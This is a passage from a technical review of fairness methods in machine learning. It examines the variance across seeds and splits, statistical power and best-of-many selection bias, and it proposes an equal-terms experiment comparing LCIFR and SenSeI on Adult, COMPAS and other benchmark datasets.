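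People near the decision boundary add to the effect. If 200 women each have about a 50% chance of a high income given their records, one run might put all of them just above the cutoff and another just below it. About half of these decisions are wrong in either case, so accuracy barely changes, but the share of women with a positive decision changes by 4 points, and the demographic parity gap changes with it.

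In Ganesh and colleagues' income data, high-earning women were the smallest of the four groups formed by gender and income. Their predictions were almost twice as likely to change during the later epochs as those of any other group, and the models were also least certain about this group.

Measures of individual fairness can be just as sensitive. Prediction consistency on Toxic Comments depends on whichever of a comment's 50 versions is closest to the cutoff. On this dataset, *SenSeI* reports a spread of 0.005 for the method's balanced accuracy and 0.043 for its prediction consistency.

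The pattern can reverse when there is little data. Zhao and Ng ran their method with five seeds on two small datasets about the time until an event. Raising the fairness weight consistently lowered their unfairness score across seeds, while predictive performance varied more. On one of the datasets, the model without a fairness penalty ordered pairs of people correctly only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

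Small groups also cause problems during training, because a penalty can make the model correct a gap that exists only by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) examines groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age. In its smallest Adult setting, the training data contains 228 such groups, which average 20 people each, five of them with a high income. The paper introduces SAFER, a penalty that ignores gaps small enough to be sampling noise. On German Credit, a statistical test found a real gap in only 0.3 of 31 groups on average, and SAFER left the log loss at about 0.53. A version that penalised every measured gap raised it to 0.69, the same as predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

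### Stable and unstable methods

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes et al. (2020) measured how unstable adversarial training is on Adult and COMPAS. They compared two existing adversarial methods with a variant that keeps a trained model fixed and learns a correction to its output. They tried 32 combinations of settings on Adult and 288 on COMPAS, each at several fairness weights and with five training runs.

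Among runs with similar parity gaps, all three methods reached about the same best accuracy, but the two existing methods' accuracy varied more and was usually lower on average. The plots pool repeated runs with different settings, so the spread reflects the risk of choosing settings carelessly as well as the effect of the seed.

Some runs collapsed under strict fairness limits. With an equalized odds gap of at most 0.01 on Adult, the best accuracy from ordinary adversarial training was 75.4%, the same as always predicting the more common label. The correction variant reached 83.5%. With a limit of 0.005 on COMPAS, ordinary adversarial training reached 53.1% and the correction variant 72.4%.

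Representation neutralisation, Du and colleagues' method of retraining only a model's final layers, gives much steadier results. Over five seeds on one fixed split, the standard deviation was 0.004 for accuracy, 0.005 for their equalized odds measure and 0.006 for the ratio of the groups' positive rates. Du and colleagues describe these as results for Adult, but their table is headed MEPS, a survey of medical spending. Freezing the encoder probably helps, since it leaves fewer weights for the seed to affect. The experiment doesn't measure variation across splits.

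A result can also be repeatable without being good. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 20 runs of a fairness correction for an early-warning system. In every run, correcting by residency changed 706 decisions, all for people in the international group. The correction selects which group to help by its size, which the seed can't affect. The only variation was in the smallest age group (778 people), whose false positive rate stayed within a range of 0.005.

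For some methods, the decision threshold matters far more than the seed. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one whose representation hides group membership, on a version of Adult with artificially shifted base rates. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 3 points for both fairness measures.

| Model | Threshold | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
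|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 84% | 24 points | 39 points |
| Hides the group | 0.5 | 78% | 1 point | 6 points |
| Ordinary | tuned, 0.22 | 78% | 40 points | 28 points |
| Hides the group | tuned, 0.17 | 69% | 4 points | 40 points |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model that hides the group is much closer to equalized odds than the ordinary model, but the ordinary model is closer at the tuned thresholds, which are those that best separated the two labels on validation data. A paper that reported only one threshold could get narrow error bars by running many seeds, but its conclusion would still depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

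### Data splits and untuned baselines

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports results for 20 random splits of Adult and COMPAS, with a new model trained and audited on each. For one small group, the usual audit, which checks whether the measured parity gap exceeds a fixed limit, reported a violation in roughly half of the splits, so the verdict from a single split would have depended heavily on which split was used. A statistical test that allows for group size found no violation on any split. A test on a small group misses all but the largest gaps, so this result isn't evidence of fairness. In one large group, the test detected a gap that was below the usual audit's limit.

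Part of the variation between splits may come from untuned baselines. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) examined the code of an earlier benchmark by Friedler and co-workers, which had found that fairness results varied widely with the split. The code tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings.

Schelter and colleagues then ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit with 16 seeds, using logistic regression and decision trees, with and without tuning, combined with five versions of fairness correction. In many cases the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness varied less. They suggest that the high variability in earlier studies might be due to a lack of tuning. Their evidence comes from one dataset with 200 people in each test set, and the tuned results still vary, so tuning reduces the variability but does not remove it.

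Errors in a baseline's setup can also look like random variation. On a dataset of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, logistic regression often scored below 50% accuracy when the numerical columns kept their original scales, while decision trees were unaffected. A fairness method that happened to rescale its inputs would seem to beat such a baseline easily.

### A one-point lead in ten runs

In the Toxic Comments experiment, *SenSeI* gives a prediction consistency of 0.773 ± 0.043 for SenSeI and 0.763 ± 0.048 for counterfactual logit pairing, over ten repeats. Each repeat used a new split and a new random 25 identity words. The paper doesn't define the ± sign. If it is a standard deviation, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is

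$$\sqrt{\frac{0.043^2+0.048^2}{10}} \approx 0.020$$

The gap is 0.010, or half a standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more consistent. Other readings of the ± sign make the result weaker still. If the ± values were standard errors, for example, the standard error of the gap would be 0.064.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.010 in a test at the usual 5% level, with separate runs for each method, the number of runs per method would have to be about

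$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.043^2+0.048^2)}{0.010^2} \approx 325$$

The other comparisons in the experiment are clearer. SenSeI's lead of 0.152 over ordinary training is more than ten standard errors. Its lead of 0.044 over SenSR is 2.3 standard errors, which is only suggestive. On Bias in Bios the reported spreads are only 0.001, so the 0.003 gap between SenSeI and logit pairing is stronger evidence of a difference than the 0.010 gap on Toxic Comments.

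Ordinary training on Toxic Comments also used new splits but no identity words, and it varied by only 0.014, so the random choice of words is a likely cause of the larger spread in the fair methods. If splits and seeds affected SenSeI as much as they affected ordinary training, they would explain about a tenth of its variance. The fairness penalty may also make training more sensitive to the split. Repeating the experiment with a fixed split and different sets of words would show which explanation is right.

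Pairing would make the comparison more precise. In each run, both methods would train on the same people with the same 25 words, and the researcher would average the ten differences. A draw that leaves out an important word would then lower both scores and have little effect on the difference. If the correlation between the two methods' scores were 0.8, about 67 pairs would be enough to detect the gap, and at a correlation of 0.5 about 164 would be needed. Readers can't calculate the correlation because the summary table in *SenSeI* gives averages and spreads but no individual runs. Ten pairs would still be too few, since even at a correlation of 0.8 the standard error of the average difference would be 0.009, about as large as the gap.

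More splits also can't replace more data. Any two random training sets that each contain 70% of the same dataset share about 70% of their members. Hundreds of repeats would give a precise comparison of the two methods on these comments, but much less evidence about how they would compare on comments from another website.

### The best of ten settings

Choosing the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.045, the highest score will on average be about 0.07 (1.54 standard deviations) above the true score. That is about seven times SenSeI's lead over logit pairing.

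The effect grows with the number of settings tried. With 5 settings the best score is about 0.05 too high, with 20 about 0.08, and with 100 about 0.11. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and 5 of a competing method therefore gives the new method an advantage of about 0.03 from luck alone.

Measuring the chosen setting again on new data removes the inflation. The benchmark that Schelter and colleagues criticised didn't do this, since it selected each method's settings by their test-set scores. Yurochkin and Sun did better by choosing their settings on a separate split and then running ten new repeats, but one split is a noisy guide to which setting is best. With the same noise of 0.045, a setting that is truly 0.02 better than another would score lower in about 38% of single comparisons.

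Reporting the best run also favours unstable methods, because a wider spread produces more extreme results. Begley and colleagues list the highest test accuracy each method reached within a given fairness limit. On COMPAS, with a parity gap of at most 0.1, this was 75.2% for ordinary adversarial training and 74.2% for the steadier correction variant. The difference is about ten people in a test set of about 1,056, and it may reflect only the wider spread of the adversarial runs.

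Large benchmarks are especially prone to this. *FairGridSearch* (Ma, Ermakova and Fabian, 2024) compared 930 models on each of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, combining six kinds of classifier and five thresholds with nine fairness methods, and scored each model by ten-fold cross-validation. No method or classifier was reliably best on all three datasets, and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy could also make fairness volatile.

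The winning model was chosen and scored on the same ten parts of the data. On German Credit, its gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women was 0.0003. The data contain about 200 creditworthy women, or about 20 in each part, so a single changed decision among them would move the average gap by about 0.005. The reported gap is a small fraction of that and would be unlikely to recur with new applicants.

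### A reporting protocol

These problems suggest the following procedure for comparing fairness methods:

1. Set the test people aside. Choose all settings, including the decision threshold and the stopping epoch, on other people.
2. Give every method the same number of settings to try, including the ordinary model without a fairness term.
3. Use the same splits and the same sampled counterfactuals for every method, and compare methods within each split.
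4. Train with several seeds on each split, and average the seeds before calculating a standard error.
5. Draw the frontier with a band around it for both fairness and usefulness.
6. Count the collapsed runs at each weight and report them separately.

The experiments in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* follow most of these steps. For the main comparisons on Adult and COMPAS, each method was trained 300 times at each weight, with three seeds on each of 100 random splits. A tenth of each training set was held out to decide when to stop training, and the frontiers have error bars in both directions.

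The paper's appendix treats the error bars as descriptive because three seeds on the same split are not independent. If the split causes a standard deviation of 0.04 and the seed one of 0.02, treating all 300 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.0026. The correct value is 0.0042, because there are only 100 different splits. Averaging the seeds within each split first did not change the ranking of the methods.

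The stopping rules favored SAFER, which could stop only at points where its validation loss was close to the best. This protects it from collapse, while its main rivals generally used their standard stopping rules. The summary table also selects each method's weight by its average test results, but with 300 runs per weight this selection matters little. On Adult, SAFER's log loss was 0.383 and its closest rival's was 0.411, with standard errors below 0.001. On German Credit, the losses were 0.535 and 0.536, with standard errors of about 0.001, so the two methods are indistinguishable there.

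Collapsed runs need to be counted separately because averages hide them. Suppose that at some weight between 10 and 20 in LCIFR's sweep on Communities and Crime, half the seeds gave the useful model (81.8% accuracy, 62.8% certified) and half gave the collapsed one (50.8% accuracy, 100% certified). The average would be 66.3% accuracy and 81.4% certified, which would look like a reasonable compromise on a plot even though no run had produced it.

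Counts can also show whether a fairness method had an effect. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports, for each of seven legal articles, the number of seeds out of five whose interval for the change in the parity gap included zero. A count near five means the method had no detectable effect. For ethnicity, no article showed a consistent change across seeds.

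Repeating training runs takes little time for small models on tabular data. SAFER's sweep on Adult took 4,200 training runs, which a laptop completed in three to six hours. LCIFR takes longer because certifying each encoder takes about eight minutes. At that rate, a sweep of ten weights on Communities and Crime would take 400 hours with 300 runs per weight, or 40 hours with 30. A producer could use the search for counterexamples to measure the spread across all runs and certify only a random subset of the encoders.

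## Comparing LCIFR and SenSeI on equal terms

LCIFR and SenSeI both train models to treat similar people similarly, but they differ in where the penalty acts, who counts as similar and what the guarantee covers.

| | LCIFR | SenSeI |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty acts on | the representation | the classifier's outputs |
| Similar people | everyone who satisfies a written rule about columns | people who are close under a metric that ignores sensitive directions |
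| Worst case or average | worst case for each person | average over people, for the worst plan within a shared budget |
| Guarantee | a proof, one person at a time, that everyone similar gets the same decision | in large samples, the average penalty on new people is close to the one in training |
| Who must cooperate | regulator, producer and consumer | the classifier's owner |
| Largest network in the experiments | 200 hidden units, 200 outputs | 2,000 hidden units on BERT vectors, about 1.6 million weights |
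| Settings for the fairness term | four: γ, δ, and the number and size of search steps | six: ρ, ε, and the number and size of steps in each of two search stages |
| Search effort on Adult | 25 steps in each of about 9,500 updates | 100 steps in each of 200,000 updates |

The counts of settings leave out those that define similarity. For LCIFR these are the tolerance α and the choice of columns that may vary, and for SenSeI they are the list of sensitive directions. The last row understates the difference in computation because SenSeI's batches on Adult hold 1,000 people and LCIFR's hold 256. Counting each person's steps separately, SenSeI's search takes about 20 billion steps to train an Adult model and LCIFR's takes about 60 million.

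Neither paper compares the two methods. Ruoss and colleagues left out other individually fair representation methods because these used a different similarity metric or had components that a solver could not certify efficiently. *SenSeI* describes fair representation learning methods as complementary to its own.

### Why the published scores don't line up

On Adult, LCIFR's baseline, trained without a fairness loss, has a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, while SenSeI's has 82.9%. Much of this gap probably comes from the batches. Yurochkin and Sun put equal numbers of high and low earners in every batch, although only about a quarter of the people in the data earn more than $50,000. A model trained this way overestimates each person's odds of a high income by a factor of about

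$$\frac{0.754}{0.246}\approx 3.1$$

so it answers "yes" whenever the true probability is above 24.6%, where an ordinary model would wait for 50%. It finds more of the high earners and mislabels more of the others, which lowers ordinary accuracy and raises balanced accuracy. LCIFR's published settings include no such balancing. Its baseline's accuracy of 83.3% and balanced accuracy of 74.7% together imply that it recognised about 58% of the high earners and 92% of everyone else.

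An independent result supports this explanation. In *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, Li, Xia and Liu (2022) report an accuracy of 84.6% and a balanced accuracy of 76.2% for a model trained on the original Adult data. These figures are much closer to LCIFR's baseline than to SenSeI's.

Without correcting for the mismatch, SenSeI with its heavy penalty scores 76.8%, higher than LCIFR's model with no penalty. The ranking reverses when each method is measured against its own baseline, since LCIFR lost 0.8 points of balanced accuracy under the gender-only rule and SenSeI lost 6.1. But that comparison is unfair to SenSeI, whose metric also ignores race and a direction made of proxies for gender.

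The fairness scores differ just as much. For ordinary training on Adult, three papers give these figures:

- LCIFR's solver certified 79.9% of people when gender could vary.
- Zhang and Sun changed each person's gender and found that 96.4% kept the same decision.
- *SenSeI* gives 86.5% for people who kept the same decision under all four combinations of gender and race.

The networks differ too, but much of the spread comes from the measures. A certified rate is a lower bound on the share of people whom a model treats like everyone similar to them. Prediction consistency is an upper bound on that share, and equals it when the test tries every version of a person that the rule allows. If LCIFR's certified rate were higher than SenSeI's consistency under one shared rule, LCIFR's model would be fairer, but a lower rate wouldn't show which model is fairer. On Adult, LCIFR certified everyone and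 SenSeI reached 96.3%, but LCIFR's rule let only gender vary, and a model without the gender and race columns also scores 100% on both measures.

### Both methods on the same data

Li and colleagues compared LCIFR and SenSeI directly. They treat two people as comparable if both have the same true label, differ in at most a set number of categorical columns, and differ by at most a set amount in every numerical column. Protected attributes may differ freely. They measure unfairness as the average difference in predicted probability between comparable pairs of real people in the test data.

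The table gives Li and colleagues' results on Adult for small neural networks, averaged over five runs. The row labels SenSR, SenSeI and LCIFR are inferred from the order in which they list their methods. AUC is the area under the curve, where 50 is chance. The last row is their own method, which trains a second network to generate realistic comparable people and then trains the classifier on whichever of them has the highest loss.

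| Method | AUC | Gap between comparable high earners | Gap between comparable low earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2 | 33.2 points | 13.0 points |
| Protected attributes deleted | 88.2 | 32.9 points | 11.8 points |
| SenSR | 86.0 | 28.7 points | 14.9 points |
| SenSeI | 86.4 | 27.9 points | 13.2 points |
| LCIFR | 87.4 | 32.5 points | 13.0 points |
| Generated comparable people | 87.9 | 17.5 points | 5.5 points |

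SenSeI reduced the gap between comparable high earners by 5.3 points and lowered AUC by 1.8 points, while LCIFR reduced the gap by 0.7 points and lowered AUC by 0.8. A quarter of the high-earning pairs had gaps above 47.8 points with ordinary training, 44.8 with LCIFR and 35.9 with SenSeI. Neither method helped low earners, but deleting the protected attributes helped them slightly without lowering AUC.

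SenSeI appears fairer here and LCIFR more accurate, but the fairness measure suits SenSeI better. SenSeI penalises differences between outputs, which is close to what the test measures, while LCIFR aims for equal decisions and allows small changes in probability. Depending on the thresholds, the test may also count people with different occupations or levels of education as comparable. If LCIFR's similarity rule lets only protected columns vary, LCIFR isn't required to treat such a pair alike, whereas SenSeI's metric ignores any difference along its sensitive directions. Li and colleagues mostly used each method's default settings, and changed some to prevent degenerate results.

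They also swept the fairness weights on Adult, from 0.1 to 100 for LCIFR and from 1,000 to 500,000 for SenSeI. Yurochkin and Sun had used a weight of 40 for SenSeI on the same dataset, so even SenSeI's weight doesn't carry over between experiments. As the weights grew, the results of the existing methods began to vary widely between seeds, so one pair of rows from such a sweep is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

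Li and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to unrealistic counterparts. A search that can change age freely may produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate, and a search over categories can stop at a fractional value, such as half a bachelor's degree. To test this explanation, they trained a new classifier only on the counterparts SenSeI's search found. Its balanced accuracy on Adult was 67.8%, compared with 76.2% after training on the original data and 40.3% after training on random records. SenSeI's counterparts therefore keep some of the data's structure but lose a good deal of it. LCIFR's search has the same weakness in principle, although this test didn't include LCIFR.

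### LCIFR against other methods

Two more papers rerun LCIFR without SenSeI. *FETA* uses a solver to look for counterexamples, which are versions of a person that differ only in protected attributes but get the opposite decision. It trains on these counterexamples, and at prediction time it gives each person the majority decision among all their versions, which guarantees that no counterexamples remain. It is compared with LCIFR at γ = 1 on three datasets.

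| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: people with a counterexample | LCIFR: accuracy | LCIFR: people with a counterexample | FETA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 76.7% | 29.8% | 72.3% | 0.2% | 75.3% |
| Adult, rebuilt with exact incomes | 81.6% | 89.4% | 81.5% | 0.05% | 79.5% |
| Law School | 82.7% | 41.2% | 74.1% | 0.008% | 84.1% |

LCIFR's best result here is on the rebuilt Adult data, where it removed almost every counterexample and kept its accuracy. The drop from 89.4% overstates the improvement, because the search could also change a person's age for the ordinary model, while LCIFR's rule covered only categorical attributes. On Law School, always predicting the more common label is right 73.0% of the time, and LCIFR was only about a percentage point better. Its near-perfect fairness there is probably close to collapse, where everyone gets the same prediction.

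Zhang and Sun compared LCIFR with three other approaches. The first, from *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, is the most similar to SenSeI of these methods because it also limits average unfairness over a distribution. The second uses mixed-integer programs to bound the largest change in output over all inputs. The third is their own training method with randomised response. Each cell gives the percentage of people in the test set whose decision stayed the same when the protected attribute was changed, followed by the accuracy in percent.

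| Data (attribute) | Ordinary | LCIFR | Distributional | Mixed-integer | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 96.4 / 83.3 | 100 / 83.1 | 99.7 / 83.2 | 94.7 / 83.1 | 100 / 83.2 |
| German Credit (gender) | 87.0 / 75.5 | 100 / 75.0 | 100 / 70.5 | 90.0 / 75.0 | 100 / 75.0 |
| COMPAS (race) | 90.1 / 72.5 | 100 / 66.4 | 100 / 55.4 | 95.7 / 56.0 | 100 / 67.8 |
| Heritage Health (gender) | 64.1 / 80.7 | 99.1 / 80.9 | 100 / 68.9 | 96.6 / 70.1 | 100 / 80.7 |
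| Law School (gender) | 25.6 / 84.4 | 51.1 / 84.4 | 90.4 / 84.0 | 98.6 / 75.7 | 100 / 84.4 |

The distributional method's perfect scores on German Credit, COMPAS and Heritage Health should be treated with caution, because the method had probably collapsed to predicting the more common label almost every time. Always predicting that label is right about 71%, 56% and 68% of the time on these datasets, and the method's accuracy is within a point of each figure. LCIFR kept far more accuracy on all three. SenSeI would not necessarily collapse too, because it penalises the change that its search finds, while the distributional method penalises a proved upper bound on the change, which can be much larger.

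Every rule in the comparison lets only a protected attribute vary, so a model that doesn't use that attribute would score 100% on all of them, but the comparison doesn't include such a model. It also reports that LCIFR took about 497 seconds to train on Adult, roughly four times as long as ordinary training.

### Did LCIFR treat half of the law students unfairly?

From the Law School row, Zhang and Sun conclude that LCIFR left 2,191 people treated unfairly, or 48.9% of a test set of about 4,480. But 25.6 and 51.1 are the certified rates that Ruoss and colleagues printed in 2020 for their baseline and for LCIFR, and both accuracies match as well. The 2020 experiment used a test set of 17,205 people, an encoder with no hidden layer, and a rule that let race vary as well as gender, while Zhang and Sun describe a network with five hidden layers. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely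 to agree to a tenth of a point on all four numbers, so the row almost certainly repeats the 2020 results. The ordinary model's 64.1% on Heritage Health is another 2020 certified rate.

LCIFR can fail to certify a person who is treated fairly, because its box also covers points where the encoder places nobody similar. The gap between the actual change in score and the change the proof must allow for can grow with the number of coordinates. Suppose a logistic regression gives each of 20 coordinates a weight of 1, and changing a person's race raises 12 of them by 0.1 and lowers the other 8 by 0.1. The score changes by 0.4, but the proof must allow for a change of up to 2.0.

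The 2020 figures therefore prove that LCIFR treated at least 51.1% of the test students like everyone similar to them. The share it treated unfairly could be anything from zero to 48.9%. The fairness weight was 0.1, and LCIFR might have certified more students with a larger one.

*FETA* contains the same misreading. An appendix table takes LCIFR's results from the 2020 paper and lists 48.9% of law students as having a counterexample, when they only lacked a certificate. The solver results in the main comparison suggest that the share of people with counterexamples can be much lower than the share without certificates. An ordinary network there had counterexamples for 41.2% of people when race and gender could vary, while the 2020 baseline left 74.4% without a certificate. This comparison is only rough because the networks are different.

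This would be easy to check directly. Under this rule, each student has one version for each combination of race and gender. The data as used for FETA has six combinations, so running the 2020 model on about 103,000 records would give the exact share of students treated fairly, without a solver. Until someone does this, neither the claim about half of the students nor the opposite claim that LCIFR was fair to nearly all of them has any support.

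The overall comparison changes without the Law School row. Over the other eight combinations of dataset and attribute that Zhang and Sun report, an average of 99.9% of people kept the same decision under LCIFR, against 100% under randomised response.

### An experiment on equal terms

A fair comparison needs one definition of similarity that both methods can use. LCIFR's rule can serve if SenSeI's distance is set to zero between people the rule counts as similar and to infinity between all others. Such a distance breaks the usual laws of geometry, because similarity can run in chains, but SenSeI's penalty doesn't need those laws. No plan with a finite budget can then move anyone outside their similarity set $S(x)$, and the penalty becomes

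$$R_{\text{out}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\tfrac{1}{K}\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2^2\right]$$

where $h(x)$ holds the $K$ logits. LCIFR's fairness loss has the same form:

$$R_{\text{rep}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\max\left(\|f(x)-f(x')\|_\infty-\delta,\;0\right)\right]$$

Both now average each person's worst case. What remains different is the thing they compare, outputs or representations, and how they measure the difference. The experiment would go as follows:

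1. Take Adult, Law School and Heritage Health, the last because it offers tasks that the encoder hasn't seen. Use the same random splits for every method.
2. Give every method the same network: 20 hidden units, a representation of 20 numbers and a logistic regression on top. Use balanced batches for all of them and choose each cutoff on validation data.
3. Use two rules. One lets only race and gender vary. The other also lets numerical columns differ by 0.3 standard deviations and, on Adult, lets "husband" and "wife" change places.
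4. Train four versions of the network: without a penalty, without a penalty or the protected columns, with $R_{\text{rep}}$, and with $R_{\text{out}}$. Use the same search for both penalties, and raise each fairness weight in ten steps until the model collapses.
5. Measure balanced accuracy, prediction consistency and the certified rate of every model. Since one experimenter holds the encoder and the classifier, a solver can also check the two together, which avoids the slack in LCIFR's box.
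6. Freeze each encoder and train new classifiers on its 20 numbers, with and without robust training, for the original task and for new ones. Include a neural network as well as a logistic regression, then repeat step 5.
7. Repeat everything with three seeds on each of 20 splits, and compare the methods within each split.
8. Run SenSeI once more with its own metric and budget, to find out what these add to the plain rule.

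Most of the software already exists. Ruoss and colleagues have published LCIFR's code, and IBM's inFairness library lists SenSeI on its *Papers implemented* page. On one dataset with one rule, testing the two penalties at ten weights each, with 60 runs per setting, would require training 1,200 models. At 497 seconds per model, the time Zhang and Sun measured for LCIFR, training would take about a week on one graphics card. Certifying all 15,060 test people in Adult for every model would take two months at 0.29 seconds each, but certifying a random 500 people per model would take two days. With that sample, a certified rate near 90% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points in a single run, and averaging over runs reduces it.

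In theory, the output penalty has the advantage on the original task. If similar people have identical representations, their outputs are identical too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Requiring only equal outputs therefore allows more models, so at perfect fairness the best of them is at least as accurate as the best model with equal representations. If $R_{\text{out}}$ gave a better frontier in practice, an owner with a single classifier would have good reason to prefer SenSeI. If $R_{\text{rep}}$ did as well or better, the likely explanation would be that it is easier to train.

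Step 6 tests whether LCIFR's extra demands are justified. The result would favour LCIFR if new classifiers on its frozen encoders stayed nearly as consistent as the original one, while the consistency of new classifiers on the other encoders fell back towards that of the model without a penalty. If the encoders trained with $R_{\text{out}}$ held up equally well, a producer could train an ordinary classifier with SenSeI and release its hidden layer, and LCIFR would lose its main advantage, though the certificates could still differ. If LCIFR led only under the box and the joint solver found no difference, its advantage would be that it is easy to certify, which matters only when the producer and the consumer are separate.

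The model without protected columns could also beat both LCIFR and SenSeI. Under the race-and-gender rule, it is perfectly fair by construction, so only accuracy needs comparing. Under the broader rule, if it tied with both methods, neither penalty would be worth the computation.

### Choosing by situation

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| One owner, tabular data, no proof required | Delete the protected columns, then add an output penalty if proxies remain |
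| One owner, tabular data, proof required | A small network with an output penalty, and a solver that checks the whole network |
| Many cooperative users, proof required | LCIFR |
| Many users who may not cooperate | Identical representations for similar people where the rule allows it |
| One owner, text | Counterfactual logit pairing, then SenSeI if rare word swaps matter |
| Many users of the same text vectors | A penalty on the encoder, with a check of every listed swap |

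An owner with one classifier gains little from LCIFR's separation of encoder and consumer. Deleting columns takes no extra training and satisfies any rule that lets only those columns vary. The owner can then test whether swapping proxies such as "husband" and "wife" still changes decisions. If it does, it makes sense to try SenSeI with a range of ρ values starting well below 40, since that weight lowered accuracy so much on Adult. Gradient boosting with BuDRO is also worth trying, because it was nearly as consistent as SenSeI on Adult and more accurate.

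SenSeI's guarantee is too loose at realistic sample sizes to satisfy a regulator who wants proof, and it holds on average rather than for a particular person. However they trained it, the owner of a small network can instead use a solver to check whether anyone similar to a given applicant would get a different decision. Large networks need a relaxed solver or smoothing.

LCIFR is the better fit when a producer supplies data representations to several teams and each team has to prove fairness for individual people. But the teams have to train robust classifiers and complete their part of the proof, so LCIFR suits departments of one company better than anonymous customers.

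A data producer can protect individuals even when customers ignore its instructions, provided the similarity rule lets only categorical attributes vary. If the producer sets those attributes to one fixed value for everyone before encoding, similar people get exactly the same vector, and no classifier can tell them apart. This fails when the rule allows numerical tolerances, because chains of similar people would all need the same vector. The available guarantees for uncooperative customers, such as FARE's, limit the gap between groups instead.

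For text, a finite list of word swaps replaces the infinite similarity set. A comment with 50 versions needs 50 predictions, and if they all agree, that proves individual fairness for those versions, whatever the size of the network. Logit pairing, which nearly matched SenSeI on Toxic Comments, is the natural first choice for a single classifier. A producer who shares text vectors can compute LCIFR's radius without a solver, by encoding all 50 versions and taking the largest distance from the original. But the check covers only the listed words, and a paraphrase that hints at the same identity could still change the decision.
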